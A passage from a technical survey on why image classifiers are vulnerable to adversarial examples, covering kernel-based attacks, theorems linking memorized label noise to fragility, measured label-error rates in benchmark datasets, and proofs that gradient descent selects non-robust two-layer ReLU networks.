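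### Attacks computed from the kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether the kernel predicts how image classifiers fail. They trained two-layer networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden neurons on MNIST and on the cars and planes in CIFAR-10, using squared loss and a small learning rate to stay close to the lazy regime. They then computed attacks from the kernel formula and the training data, without using the trained weights, by shifting every pixel in the direction that most reduced the kernel's score for the correct class. The kernel's gradients stayed closely aligned with the networks' throughout training. The kernel attacks lowered robust accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks themselves, eventually to 0%.

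This is good evidence that the kernel captures the fragility of lazy networks, even on images, where attackers can't reach differently labelled training points. It isn't evidence that fitted noise causes the fragility, because Tsilivis and Kempe used the standard labels and added no noise. Networks with different random starting weights all had gradients close to the kernel's, which explains why attacks transfer between networks with the same design and training data. This similarity does not by itself explain why attacks transfer between networks trained on different halves of the data.

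They also split the kernel's prediction into one part for each eigenvector and tested each part as a classifier. Parts with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many later parts predicted the label well on unaltered images but failed under attack. Gradient descent fits the parts with large eigenvalues first, so even when every label is correct, robustness can fall during training and early stopping can help. Keeping only the robust parts gave some robustness on cars and planes, but on the ten digits it could not give useful accuracy without losing robustness.

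### Outside the lazy regime

The kernel does change in ordinary training. Tsilivis and Kempe trained a six-layer convolutional network, a standard design for images, on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and tracked its kernel on one batch of images. The kernel changed direction rapidly in the first epochs (passes over the training data) and then more slowly, while its size kept growing. Under adversarial training, it changed direction faster and further, then nearly stopped. It ended up orders of magnitude smaller than after ordinary training, with more of its weight on the largest eigenvalues.

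Adversarial training seems to work partly by changing the features, which a theory with a fixed kernel cannot describe. In a small follow-up experiment, progress stalled when the features were frozen partway through adversarial training, and the earlier they were frozen, the wider the gap between standard and robust accuracy.

Once the features change, the labels, including wrong ones, help shape the kernel. Fitted noise might then alter the features instead of staying in narrow spikes or in the tail. The formula for how much of each pattern the model has fitted no longer holds, and neither does the optimal stopping time derived from it.

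Kernel regression that starts from zero can end only at the minimum-norm interpolator, but a feature-learning network can fit the training data exactly in many ways, and the fit it reaches can depend on its starting weights and learning rate. A proof that the minimum-norm solution is fragile therefore does not show that the network's solution is fragile.

Image classifiers also usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared loss. Cross-entropy penalizes a low probability for the correct class. It can approach zero but never reach it, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by making its outputs larger. A large norm is therefore weak evidence of fragility, because doubling all the outputs doubles their sensitivity to the input but leaves every classification, and so every adversarial example, unchanged.

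Noise also plays a different role in classification than in regression. In the regression theorems every label is slightly off and the risk can grow without limit, whereas in classification most labels are exactly right and the error rate cannot exceed 100%. If 1% of the labels are wrong and an attacker in the unit square can reach eight training points from each input, only about 8% of inputs have a mislabelled point within reach. With 785 training points within reach, almost every input has one. On CIFAR-10, mislabelled images are out of the attacker's reach, so they can make a network fragile only by changing its output far from the images themselves.

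## Does memorizing mislabelled examples make deep networks fragile?

If a model has fitted a training image of a cat mislabelled "dog", an attacker who can alter another cat photograph enough to match that image can fool the model, whatever its kernel, weight norm or training method. How much of deep networks' fragility this explains depends on how many test inputs are close enough to a mislabelled example for an attacker to make them match it.

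### Two theorems for any model that fits the noise

Sanyal and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem. Choose K balls of radius ρ in the input space. Together they must contain at least a share c₁ of the data, each must contain at least c₂/K, and no ball may contain inputs from two classes. Flip each training label with probability η. If the number of training examples is at least

(K / ηc₂) ln(K/δ),

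then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training set exactly has an adversarial risk of at least c₁ at attack radius 2ρ.

In the proof, a random training example lands in a given ball and gets a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/K. With this many examples, the chance that a given ball contains no mislabelled example is at most δ/K, so the chance that any of the K balls lacks one is at most δ. If every ball has one, the attacker can move any input in the balls onto a mislabelled example, because any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart.

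A small fraction of wrong labels can be enough to make a classifier fragile. Suppose the data form 100 equally common clusters, each of a single class, and 1% of the labels are wrong. With about 92,000 training examples, there is a 99% chance that an attacker who can move an input anywhere within its cluster can fool any classifier that fits all the training labels, whatever the input. Test error can still be zero, because the classifier could be right everywhere except at the mislabelled training examples, and a new input almost never coincides with one.

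Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, object that real data may not form such balls. In CIFAR-10, distances within a class are similar to distances between classes, so a ball wide enough to hold many images of one class would probably hold images of others too. Their own theorem drops both assumptions. Take any bounded region C that contains a share μ(C) of the data, and let N be its covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it. If the number of training examples is at least

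(8N / μ(C)η) ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every exact fit has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4 at attack radius ρ.

The factor of a quarter comes from halving twice. One of the two classes makes up at least half of the data in C, and the proof considers only that class. Some of the N balls may contain so little of it that no training example lands there. The proof therefore discards every ball with less than 1/(2N) of the class, which loses at most half of the class because there are only N balls. By the same calculation as before, each remaining ball contains enough of the class for a mislabelled example to land in it.

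In two dimensions, the number of examples required is modest. With an attack radius of 0.1 in l-infinity distance, the balls are squares of side 0.1, and 100 of them cover the unit square. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 66,000 examples are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, an adversarial risk of at least a quarter. The number actually needed is much lower. If the data are spread evenly, 1,000 examples put a mislabelled one within the attack radius of about 98% of inputs.

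Random label errors are also nearly as harmful as deliberately chosen ones, measured by how many inputs lie near a mislabelled example. Paleka and Sanyal compare random errors with those of a poisoner who chooses which examples to mislabel so that as many inputs as possible are within the attack radius of one. Random errors at the same rate produce at least half the poisoner's adversarial risk if the attack radius is doubled and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

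### Experiments with wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect on a toy problem. They made 4,000 training images by copying one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 from MNIST and adding random noise to every pixel. They flipped some of the labels, trained a network with four fully connected layers, and attacked it with changes of up to 64/255 (about 0.25) per pixel.

The variance of the pixel noise determined whether the network could memorize the flipped labels:

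- At a variance of 0.1, images of the same digit were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels. Its error stayed low with and without an attack.
- At 0.3, test error and error under attack were both zero as long as the wrong labels stayed unfitted. Once the network began to fit them, test error remained very low but error under attack rose rapidly.
- At 0.5, the network fitted every label. Test error rose, and error under attack rose more.

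In the middle case, fitted noise seems to cause all of the fragility. Sanyal and colleagues' theorem can't explain these results, although they describe the results as consistent with it. With pixel noise of variance 0.3, two noisy copies of the same digit differ by more than 0.25 in roughly three quarters of their pixels, so the attacker can't move a test image onto a mislabelled training image. The wrong labels must have changed the network's output far from the mislabelled images, as fitted noise does in a linear model.

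They also reduced the network's activations before the last layer to two dimensions and found that most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class. For example, 0s that the attack made the network classify as 1s lay near training 0s with the label 1. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last layer classifies both groups as 1 from these same activations, so they would tend to lie close together even if the images were far apart in pixel space.

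The change during training is more convincing evidence. By iteration 20, the network classified the correctly labelled training images well but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. It had far fewer adversarial examples then than at iteration 160, when it had fitted all the wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that this is one reason early stopping has worked as a defence.

The effect also appears on real data. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to varying shares of the full MNIST training set and trained a four-layer convolutional network. They did the same on CIFAR-10 with three standard architectures. In each case, error under attack rose sharply with the share of random labels, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. By Paleka and Sanyal's reading of the CIFAR-10 results, a DenseNet121 network trained with 10% label noise reached 80% error when the attack could change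 each colour value by up to 0.004. With 70% label noise, it reached the same error at a limit of 0.001.

Those limits are about one colour step and a quarter of a step. At the usual limit of eight steps, ordinary networks already fail on practically every image, so extra label noise can hardly raise their failure rate. The experiments therefore show that label noise lets smaller attacks succeed, but not that it explains why attacks at the usual limit succeed.

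### What adversarial training leaves unfitted

If fitting wrong labels conflicts with robustness, an adversarially trained network should fail to fit some of them. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's training images. An ordinary network fitted all of these labels. A network adversarially trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel failed to fit the labels of 997 training images, 994 of which were wrongly labelled.

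So almost all the training images that the network failed to fit had noisy labels. But 15% random labels should leave well over 6,000 images with a wrong label, and the network still fitted most of these. Sanyal and colleagues overstate the result when they say that robust training ignores label noise, because the network ignored perhaps a seventh of it.

Adversarially trained networks also failed to fit some correctly labelled but unusual images. A network has to memorize the label of a rare kind of cat, just as it does for a dog mislabelled as a cat, because it can't predict either label from the rest of the training set. A network that doesn't fit the rare cat is less accurate on similar cats in the test set. Sanyal and colleagues matched individual test errors of adversarially trained networks to unfitted training images of this kind, and argue that failing to fit such images explains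 part of the accuracy that adversarial training loses.

A model that cannot memorize mislabelled examples may avoid this fragility altogether. In one constructed problem, inputs lie close to whole numbers, and the label depends on certain binary digits of the nearest whole number. One type of model rounds the input and uses only the digits of the result. It gives all inputs near the same whole number the same label, so it cannot fit a wrong label that sits among right ones, and the best such model is both accurate and robust. Another type labels arbitrary intervals of the number line, so it can give a single mislabelled point its own label. It can fit all the training data and still have zero test error, but when there are enough training examples, an attacker can fool at least 10% of the time any model of this type that fits them all.

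### The gap between the theorems and the experiments

The effect is already visible with 50,000 training examples. But for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that their theorem would need more than 10^784 examples to guarantee anything about the whole image space at an attack radius of 0.2. Counting the covering cubes exactly gives about 10^548, which is also unachievable.

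Real digits fill only a tiny part of that space, and the theorem allows a smaller region C. If the data vary in only k directions, the covering number depends on k instead of the number of pixels. Paleka and Sanyal tested whether this could make the explanation work for CIFAR-10. If nearness to mislabelled examples caused the errors, the error rate would depend on how many of them lie within the perturbation radius, and that number is proportional to the noise rate times the radius to the power k. For DenseNet121, a fourfold increase in radius made up for a sevenfold cut in noise. This requires 4^k = 7, so k would be about 1.4, but photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles vary in more than one or two ways.

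Paleka and Sanyal's Proposition 4 shows that a proof needing fewer examples would have to assume more about the data or the learner. In their counterexample, the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. The true class is 1 if the first coordinate exceeds 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and the attack radius is below 1/4. Even with 1.01^d training examples (about 19 trillion at CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions) and any noise rate below 100%, there is very probably a classifier that fits every noisy label and whose adversarial risk tends to zero as d grows.

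This classifier follows the true rule except at the mislabelled training examples, where it reproduces the wrong labels. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always nearly perpendicular, which puts them about 1.4 apart. A new input therefore hardly ever has a training example within 1/4, so an attacker can almost never move it onto a mislabelled one. Nearly all points also have a first coordinate close to zero, which is far from the class boundary.

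Ordinary networks evidently do not fit noise this neatly. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate the difference with data on a line in a two-dimensional space. In their example, a model fits each wrong label with a T-shaped region. The stem meets the line at a single point, so test error does not change. The bar runs parallel to the line, just above it, and an attacker can push any input beneath the bar up into the wrong class. A few mislabelled examples then make a constant share of all inputs vulnerable, whereas a model that makes exceptions only at single points has an adversarial risk proportional to the attack radius.

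The T shapes are an assumption, but a small experiment supports it. The experiment used 50 points in three dimensions, with almost no variation in the third, and 10% of the labels were flipped. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons was trained until it fitted every label. A shift of 0.04 in the third coordinate was enough to change the predicted class of nearly every point, although circles of radius 0.04 around the mislabelled points covered only a small part of the plane. The same pattern appeared in three separate runs.

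Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that something similar holds for all networks with one hidden layer. The number of examples needed to force a constant adversarial risk would then grow only polynomially with the dimension and the number of neurons. This moves the explanation from the noise claim towards the selection claim, because a robust exact fit exists but the network learns a different one.

Fitting noisy labels may also change which patterns a network relies on. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes networks trained on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, with 20% to 100% of the labels randomized. Networks trained with more noise showed less preference for coarse, low-frequency patterns, which tend to be robust, and used non-robust features more. Such a change could affect every input, even those far from any mislabelled example.

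### Human mistakes do less damage

All of these experiments used random wrong labels, but people don't mislabel images at random. Paleka and Sanyal compared the two kinds of error using CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which pair the original CIFAR images with new labels from human annotators. About 9% of the CIFAR-10N labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100N labels are wrong. They trained ResNet34 networks to exactly fit the human labels, the original labels, or labels with uniformly random errors at the same rate as in the human labels.

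Random errors reduced robustness more than human ones did on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorized the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

One possible reason is that people mostly mislabel unusual images. Suppose half the data fall into a few common groups and half into many rare ones. Random errors soon put a wrong label in every common group, so every exact fit is fragile on a sizeable share of inputs. If the same number of errors all fall in the rare groups, each puts very few inputs at risk, and an exact fit can be almost robust. In CIFAR-10N, the images that annotators mislabelled were indeed harder than average to predict from the rest of the training set.

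Human errors are also closer to the true class than random errors are. An annotator may mistake a dog on grass for a deer but is unlikely to mistake it for an aeroplane. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-100N name a class from the same broad group as the true one. For random errors the figure would be about 4%, since each group has five of the hundred classes. *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) measures how much information each training example adds to a network's weights, and finds that human errors in CIFAR-10N add more than correct labels do but less than random flips. Fitting a dog labelled as a deer presumably distorts the network's learned function less than fitting the same dog labelled as an aeroplane.

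### How many labels are wrong?

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated the rate of label errors in ten widely used data sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, and the true rates are probably higher because nobody checked the unflagged labels.

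A more thorough check of ImageNet has roughly doubled the estimated rate of label errors. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images with help from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed no object from any ImageNet class.

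| Data set | Labels checked | Share wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | test | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | test | 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | test | 5.85% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet | validation | 5.83% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet | validation | about 12% | Volkov and colleagues |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | whole set | about 10% | Northcutt and colleagues |
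| Food-101N (food photographs) | labels from the web | 18.4% | Li and colleagues |

Most of these figures are for test or validation labels, but networks memorize training labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports a rougher check of ImageNet's training set. A trained model's predictions matched about 90% of the labels, though some of the mismatches must be the model's mistakes.

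Deep networks do memorize mislabelled examples, including modern networks that start from pretrained weights. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained image classifiers for 40 epochs on data sets with human and artificial labelling errors, and the classifiers fit 99% to 100% of the wrong labels.

### How much fragility can label noise account for?

Memorizing mislabelled examples can explain very little of the fragility of networks trained on the small benchmarks. If CIFAR-10's training labels are wrong as often as its test labels, about 270 of the 50,000 are wrong. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiment, training on human labels with about 17 times as many errors hardly made the network more fragile, so correcting those 270 would probably not make it much more robust.

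MNIST is an even clearer case. Only about one label in 700 is wrong, and training digits with a different label are much farther from an input than the attacker can move it. Yet Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifiers misclassified every attacked digit.

Label noise could matter more on ImageNet and data from the web, where error rates are 6% to 18%. Northcutt and colleagues found that label errors in common benchmarks are mainly systematic confusions between particular classes. Such errors are closer to the human errors that did little harm on CIFAR-10 than to the random flips that did a lot. But the robustness comparison covers only small images and one architecture, so label noise could do more harm on ImageNet.

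Random label noise makes networks easier to fool, sometimes much easier, but networks trained on almost perfectly labelled data are already easy to fool. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that removing noisy labels is not enough to make a network robust. They suspect that poor internal representations cause part of the remaining fragility, and they found that training on finer-grained labels helped.

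## Why does gradient descent choose a fragile network when a robust one exists?

Label noise explains little of the fragility of networks trained on clean data. Another explanation, the selection claim, is that many networks fit the data, some of them robust, but training produces a fragile one. Mathematicians have proved that this happens in two-layer networks trained on certain kinds of data. They start from a theorem about where gradient descent ends up, then show that every network at such an endpoint is fragile.

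### Where gradient descent ends up

A two-layer ReLU network with k neurons computes

N(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₖ max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ).

Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and bias of neuron j, and vⱼ is the weight on its output. The sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Labels y are +1 or −1, so the network classifies an example correctly when yN(x) is positive.

Such a network is homogeneous. Multiplying all its weights and biases by 3 multiplies every output by 9 and changes no classification. Its classifications therefore depend only on the proportions between the parameters.

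Suppose training minimizes the sum of e^(−yN(x)) over the training examples. (The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, leads to the same results.) Once the network classifies every example correctly, making its parameters larger always lowers this loss, so they grow without limit. As they grow, the examples with the smallest yN(x) dominate the loss. If two examples have values of 1 and 2, their losses are 0.37 and 0.14. When all outputs are ten times larger, the first loss is about 22,000 times the second. From then on, training mostly raises the smallest value relative to the size of the parameters.

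The corresponding optimization problem is the maximum-margin problem in parameter space: find the parameters θ with the smallest ‖θ‖² for which yN(x) is at least 1 on every training example. Its solution is the classification counterpart of the minimum-norm interpolator.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that training leads towards a KKT point of this problem. For ReLU networks, their proof covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the proportions between the parameters settle, which Lyu and Li had left open. The combined theorem requires only that the network is homogeneous and at some point reaches a small enough loss, which implies that it classifies every training example correctly. The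 theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, including outside the lazy regime.

A KKT point (named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) is a setting of the parameters that satisfies all the constraints and that no small change can improve, to first order, because any change that shrinks the parameters pushes some example's yN(x) below 1. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) showed that training a two-layer ReLU network can end at a KKT point that is not even the best setting in its neighbourhood. A proof that training produces fragile networks therefore has to cover every KKT point, not just the best one.

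In a two-layer network, the KKT conditions tie every neuron to the training examples:

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢ.

Both sums run over the examples on which neuron j is active, and an example exactly at the neuron's threshold may count in part. Each coefficient λᵢ is nonnegative, and it is zero unless yᵢN(xᵢ) = 1. The same coefficients determine both a neuron's weights and its bias, so training can end with only some combinations of the two.

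### A robust network and a smaller one

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates the problem with training inputs that are all perpendicular to one another. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, there could be 10,000 such inputs, each of length 100, with half labelled +1 and half −1. Any two would be about 141 apart.

One robust network has a neuron for each example, with wⱼ = 2xⱼ/10,000, bⱼ = −1 and vⱼ = yⱼ. Each neuron gets an input of 2 − 1 = 1 from its own example and 0 − 1 = −1 from every other example, so it switches on only for its own. An attacker has to move an example by 50 to switch on any other neuron and by about 71 to change the class. The 71 is half the distance between two examples, so no classifier can do better on all of them.

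If we halve the weights wⱼ and set the biases to zero, the network still outputs +1 or −1 correctly on every training example, but each example now leaves all the other neurons exactly at their thresholds. An attacker can then flip the classification of a positive example with a perturbation of length 1.4, by adding a small multiple of each of the 5,000 negative examples. Each negative neuron switches on slightly, and together they outweigh the single positive neuron.

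The network can be even smaller, with one neuron per class. Each neuron's weights are the sum of its class's examples, divided by 10,000. The table gives the squared parameter norm ‖θ‖² of each network after rescaling its neurons to minimize the norm without changing any output.

| Network | Neurons | Squared parameter norm | Shortest attack that changes the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with biases | 10,000 | about 20,000 | 71 |
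| One neuron per example, no biases | 10,000 | 200 | 1.4 |
| One neuron per class, no biases | 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

All three networks fit the training data equally well. The maximum-margin problem favours the smaller ones, which are also more fragile. These networks are illustrations, and training would not necessarily produce them. *Feature Averaging* (2024) links fragility to a similar merging of features by gradient descent.

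### Why a large margin does not mean robustness

The word "margin" can refer to two quantities. The parameter margin is the smallest value of yN(x) on the training set, divided by ‖θ‖². The input margin is the shortest distance an attacker must move a training example to change its predicted class.

In a linear model without a bias, the smallest weights w that make y(w·x) at least 1 for every example also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example, because an example's distance from the boundary is y(w·x)/‖w‖.

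In a network with a hidden layer, the input margin also depends on how steeply the output changes between the training examples. The first two networks in the table both output 1 on a positive example. Near that example, the robust network's output changes by at most 0.02 per unit of movement, while the output of the network without biases changes by up to 0.71. The robust network needs its biases to keep the other neurons off while an attacker moves the input. But the biases add to the parameter norm, and the network can fit the training examples without them.

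Lyu and Li point out that the two margins are still related, because an example's input margin is at least its yN(x) divided by the network's Lipschitz constant, with both computed after scaling the parameters to length 1. They suggest that longer training should therefore make networks more robust, and they tested this with a convolutional network on MNIST. The network had fitted the training set after 38 passes over the data. By 10,000 passes, its parameter margin had grown about 21-fold and it had become noticeably more robust to l2 attacks, including on test images. But over the last 9,000 passes, the parameter margin grew 2.6-fold while robustness barely improved at some attack lengths.

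A growing parameter margin does not necessarily make a network less robust than it was earlier in training. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir compare the trained network with the most robust network that fits the same data. A network can become more robust during training and still end up far less robust than that one.

### Why every endpoint is fragile

The general theorem covers training inputs of length √d in d dimensions that are nearly perpendicular. Let p be the largest dot product between two different inputs, ignoring its sign. Vardi and colleagues prove that if there are at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) training examples, an attacker can fool every KKT point on every one of them by using a single vector:

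z = η(y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ),

where m is the number of examples and η is a small positive number. Subtracting z from any positive example, or adding it to any negative one, changes the class. A version of the one-neuron-per-example network fits the same data and resists attacks of length proportional to √d.

Subtracting z from a positive example removes a little of every positive example and adds a little of every negative one. By the KKT conditions, the weights of a neuron with positive vⱼ are a combination of the yᵢxᵢ with nonnegative coefficients. Each yᵢxᵢ has a positive dot product with the signed sum of all the examples, because its product with itself is d and its overlaps with the others add up to less than d. Subtracting z therefore never raises the input to a positive neuron and, for the same reason, never lowers the input to a negative one.

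The KKT conditions prevent negative neurons from starting far below their thresholds, where they could stay off despite the perturbation, as they do in the robust network. If a neuron is active on a single example in 10,000 dimensions, its bias must be one ten-thousandth of what its weights contribute on that example, with the same sign. In the robust network the bias is −1 and the weights contribute 2, so training cannot end at that network. At a KKT point, the negative neurons that are off are only slightly below their thresholds. The first part of the perturbation brings them all up to their thresholds, and the rest lowers the network's output by at least 2.

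The proof also needs the output to start at exactly 1. If an example had a larger output, its coefficient λᵢ would be zero, and its output would have to come entirely from its overlaps with other examples. Vardi and colleagues show that these overlaps are too small to produce an output that large.

The perturbation z can be short because it combines small multiples of the training examples. The signed sum of m nearly perpendicular vectors of length √d has length about √(md). Scaling this sum by a factor of order 1/m is enough for the attack, so z has length of order √(d/m) when the classes are of similar size. With 3,333 perpendicular inputs in 10,000 dimensions, the constants in the proof give a length of about 9, compared with 100 for the inputs.

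The guarantee is much weaker for random inputs. The theorem covers only about a dozen random inputs in 10,000 dimensions, because random vectors are not quite perpendicular. With the same constants, the perturbation is then about twice as long as the inputs, which is too large to show that the network is fragile. The theorem becomes informative for random data only well above 100,000 dimensions.

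The experiments suggest that the proof is far too conservative. Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on random inputs with 100 to 1,000 dimensions, using up to about 31,600 examples, until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. At least 92% of the training examples had outputs within 10% of the smallest. The signed sum of these examples gave a single perturbation that changed the predicted class of all of them at a length well below √d. Networks with 100 and 8,000 neurons were about equally fragile.

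However, the labels in these experiments were random, so the networks had no pattern to learn and were memorizing noise. The experiments alone cannot show whether the noise or gradient descent's choice of network made them fragile. The theorem avoids this problem because it holds for any labelling in which both classes are well represented. But it doesn't cover how well the network predicts on new inputs, and a network that predicts badly on those is of little interest even if it is robust.

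### The same solutions predict well

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, address both problems. Their data come in k clusters, each a round cloud of inputs around a centre of length √d. The centres are nearly perpendicular, and all inputs from a cluster have the same label, with no errors. The number of training examples can be much larger than the number of dimensions. They prove three things:

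- If the training set has at least k(ln d)² examples, which is enough to include some from every cluster, then with high probability every KKT point classifies nearly all new inputs correctly.
- A network with one neuron per cluster also does this, and an attacker needs a perturbation longer than √d/8 to fool it on a typical input.
- An attacker can fool every KKT point on nearly all new inputs with a perturbation of order √(d/k), if each class has a fair share of the clusters.

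These results hold at any width, so making the network larger does not help. They also apply to feature-learning networks, which the kernel results do not cover.

A linear model shows where the √(d/k) comes from. Suppose the data form 25 very tight clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with perpendicular centres of length 100. The model's weights are the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label, divided by 10,000. The model outputs the correct label, +1 or −1, at every centre. Its weights have length 0.05, so a perturbation of length 20 can bring the output at a centre to zero. The centres are 141 apart, so a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example would withstand perturbations of almost 71.

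The linear model is fragile because it responds to all 25 cluster directions, and an attacker can push a little along each of them. A robust network responds only to the direction of the input's cluster. Frei and colleagues prove that a trained ReLU network, though not linear, is sensitive to all the cluster directions in much the same way.

This strongly supports the selection claim but does not support the noise claim. Frei and colleagues cap the size of the training set at a number that grows faster than any power of d. In a much larger set, stray examples from one cluster would land close to the centre of another and act like label noise. Exact fitting alone doesn't explain the fragility either, since the nearest-neighbour rule also fits these data exactly and is robust.

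The theorem for clustered data also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The perturbation of Vardi and colleagues depends on the training examples, so it can explain why networks trained on the same data share adversarial examples, but not why networks trained on different data do. In the clustered setting, the perturbation depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so two networks trained on separate samples from the same clusters share it. Szegedy and colleagues similarly found that some attacks transferred between networks trained on different halves of MNIST. The theorem shows that a shared perturbation exists, but not that every attack computed from one network will fool the other, so it is compatible with the lower transfer rate they found between the halves.

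The match with universal perturbations is less close, because the attacker has to subtract the vector from inputs in one class and add it to inputs in the other, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added the same pattern to every photograph. With only two classes, adding the vector to every input would fool the network on only one class.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

**Nearly perpendicular data.** Raw photographs are far from perpendicular because pixel values are never negative. Even two images made of independent random pixel values between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, compared with 0 for perpendicular vectors. Even if CIFAR-10's images were perpendicular, the theorem of Vardi and colleagues would cover at most 1,024 of its 50,000 training images. They also prove a version for larger training sets that requires only the examples with yN(x) exactly equal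 to 1 to be few and nearly perpendicular, but Frei and colleagues note that it is unclear in advance when this holds.

The clustered setting removes the limit on the number of training examples but strictly limits the number of clusters. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the formal condition allows at most 307 clusters, even if their centres are perpendicular and the inputs within each cluster are almost identical. If inputs typically lie at a distance of 1 from their cluster's centre, which is itself about 55 from the origin, the limit drops to nine. If the clusters are as wide as the theorem permits, even two require more than a million dimensions. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, including for data that no straight boundary can separate.

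The network becomes more fragile as the number of clusters, k, grows. In the linear example, the shortest successful attack is shorter than it would be on the most robust network achievable, by a factor of √(k/2). That factor is about 3.5 for 25 clusters, and reaching 100 would take 20,000 clusters. If real classes consist of only a few distinct groups, this mechanism makes networks somewhat fragile but cannot explain attacks too small for a person to notice. Photographs of cats vary in many ways, but nobody has shown that they form thousands of perpendicular clusters.

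The proofs of fragility cover only two-layer networks, and Vardi and colleagues list deeper networks as an open question. The theorem about KKT points also covers deep networks if they are homogeneous, which excludes skip connections and most biases. Ji and Telgarsky found that the margins also settled during training in a DenseNet, which has both.

The theorem describes the limit of unlimited training time, which training approaches very slowly. For a two-layer network, the loss falls roughly as 1/(t ln t), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Reaching a loss of 10⁻³⁰ takes a t of around 10²⁸, and Vardi and colleagues reached it only by raising the learning rate throughout training. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a network trained for a finite time is best described as an approximate KKT point. The experiments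 by Vardi and colleagues suggest that networks close to the limit are already fragile, but they don't cover networks that stop training at an ordinary loss.

The network that gradient descent converges to is not always fragile. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) proves that a two-neuron network trained on two examples converges to the most robust classifier possible, although extremely slowly. Whether a network with a large parameter margin also has a large input margin depends on the data.

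The existing proofs of fragility are for plain gradient descent on ReLU networks. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the KKT result to other training methods, including one that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Each method measures parameter size differently and therefore has its own maximum-margin problem, so the proofs do not apply directly to these methods. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) studies nearly the same clustered data and argues, partly by proof and partly from experiments, that gradient flow finds a robust network when a different activation function replaces the ReLU.

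## What do fragile networks learn, and can training be changed to avoid it?

The KKT results of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues show that trained two-layer networks are fragile on certain data, but do not describe what each neuron has learned. Min and Vidal suggest that on clustered data, each neuron learns the average of its class's cluster centres instead of a single centre. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues name this behaviour and prove that gradient descent produces it under certain conditions.

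### What averaging costs

Suppose the data form 100 clusters, 50 positive and 50 negative, whose centres are perpendicular vectors of length 1 (an orthonormal set). Let P be the sum of the positive centres and N the sum of the negative ones. The averaging classifier has one neuron for each:

F(x) = max(0, P·x) − max(0, N·x).

Using sums instead of averages only rescales the output here. At a positive centre, P·x is 1, because the centre's dot product is 1 with itself and 0 with every other centre. N·x is 0, so the output is 1.

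An attacker can subtract 0.01 times every positive centre and add 0.01 times every negative one. This perturbation has length √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1. It lowers P·x by 50 × 0.01, from 1 to 0.5, and raises N·x from 0 to 0.5. The output is then 0, and any longer step in the same direction flips the class. With K centres, the length needed to bring the output to 0 is 1/√K.

Min and Vidal compare this with a classifier that has one neuron per centre and raises each neuron's response to a power, such as the third:

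G(x) = Σ max(0, μ·x)³ over positive centres μ − Σ max(0, μ·x)³ over negative centres μ.

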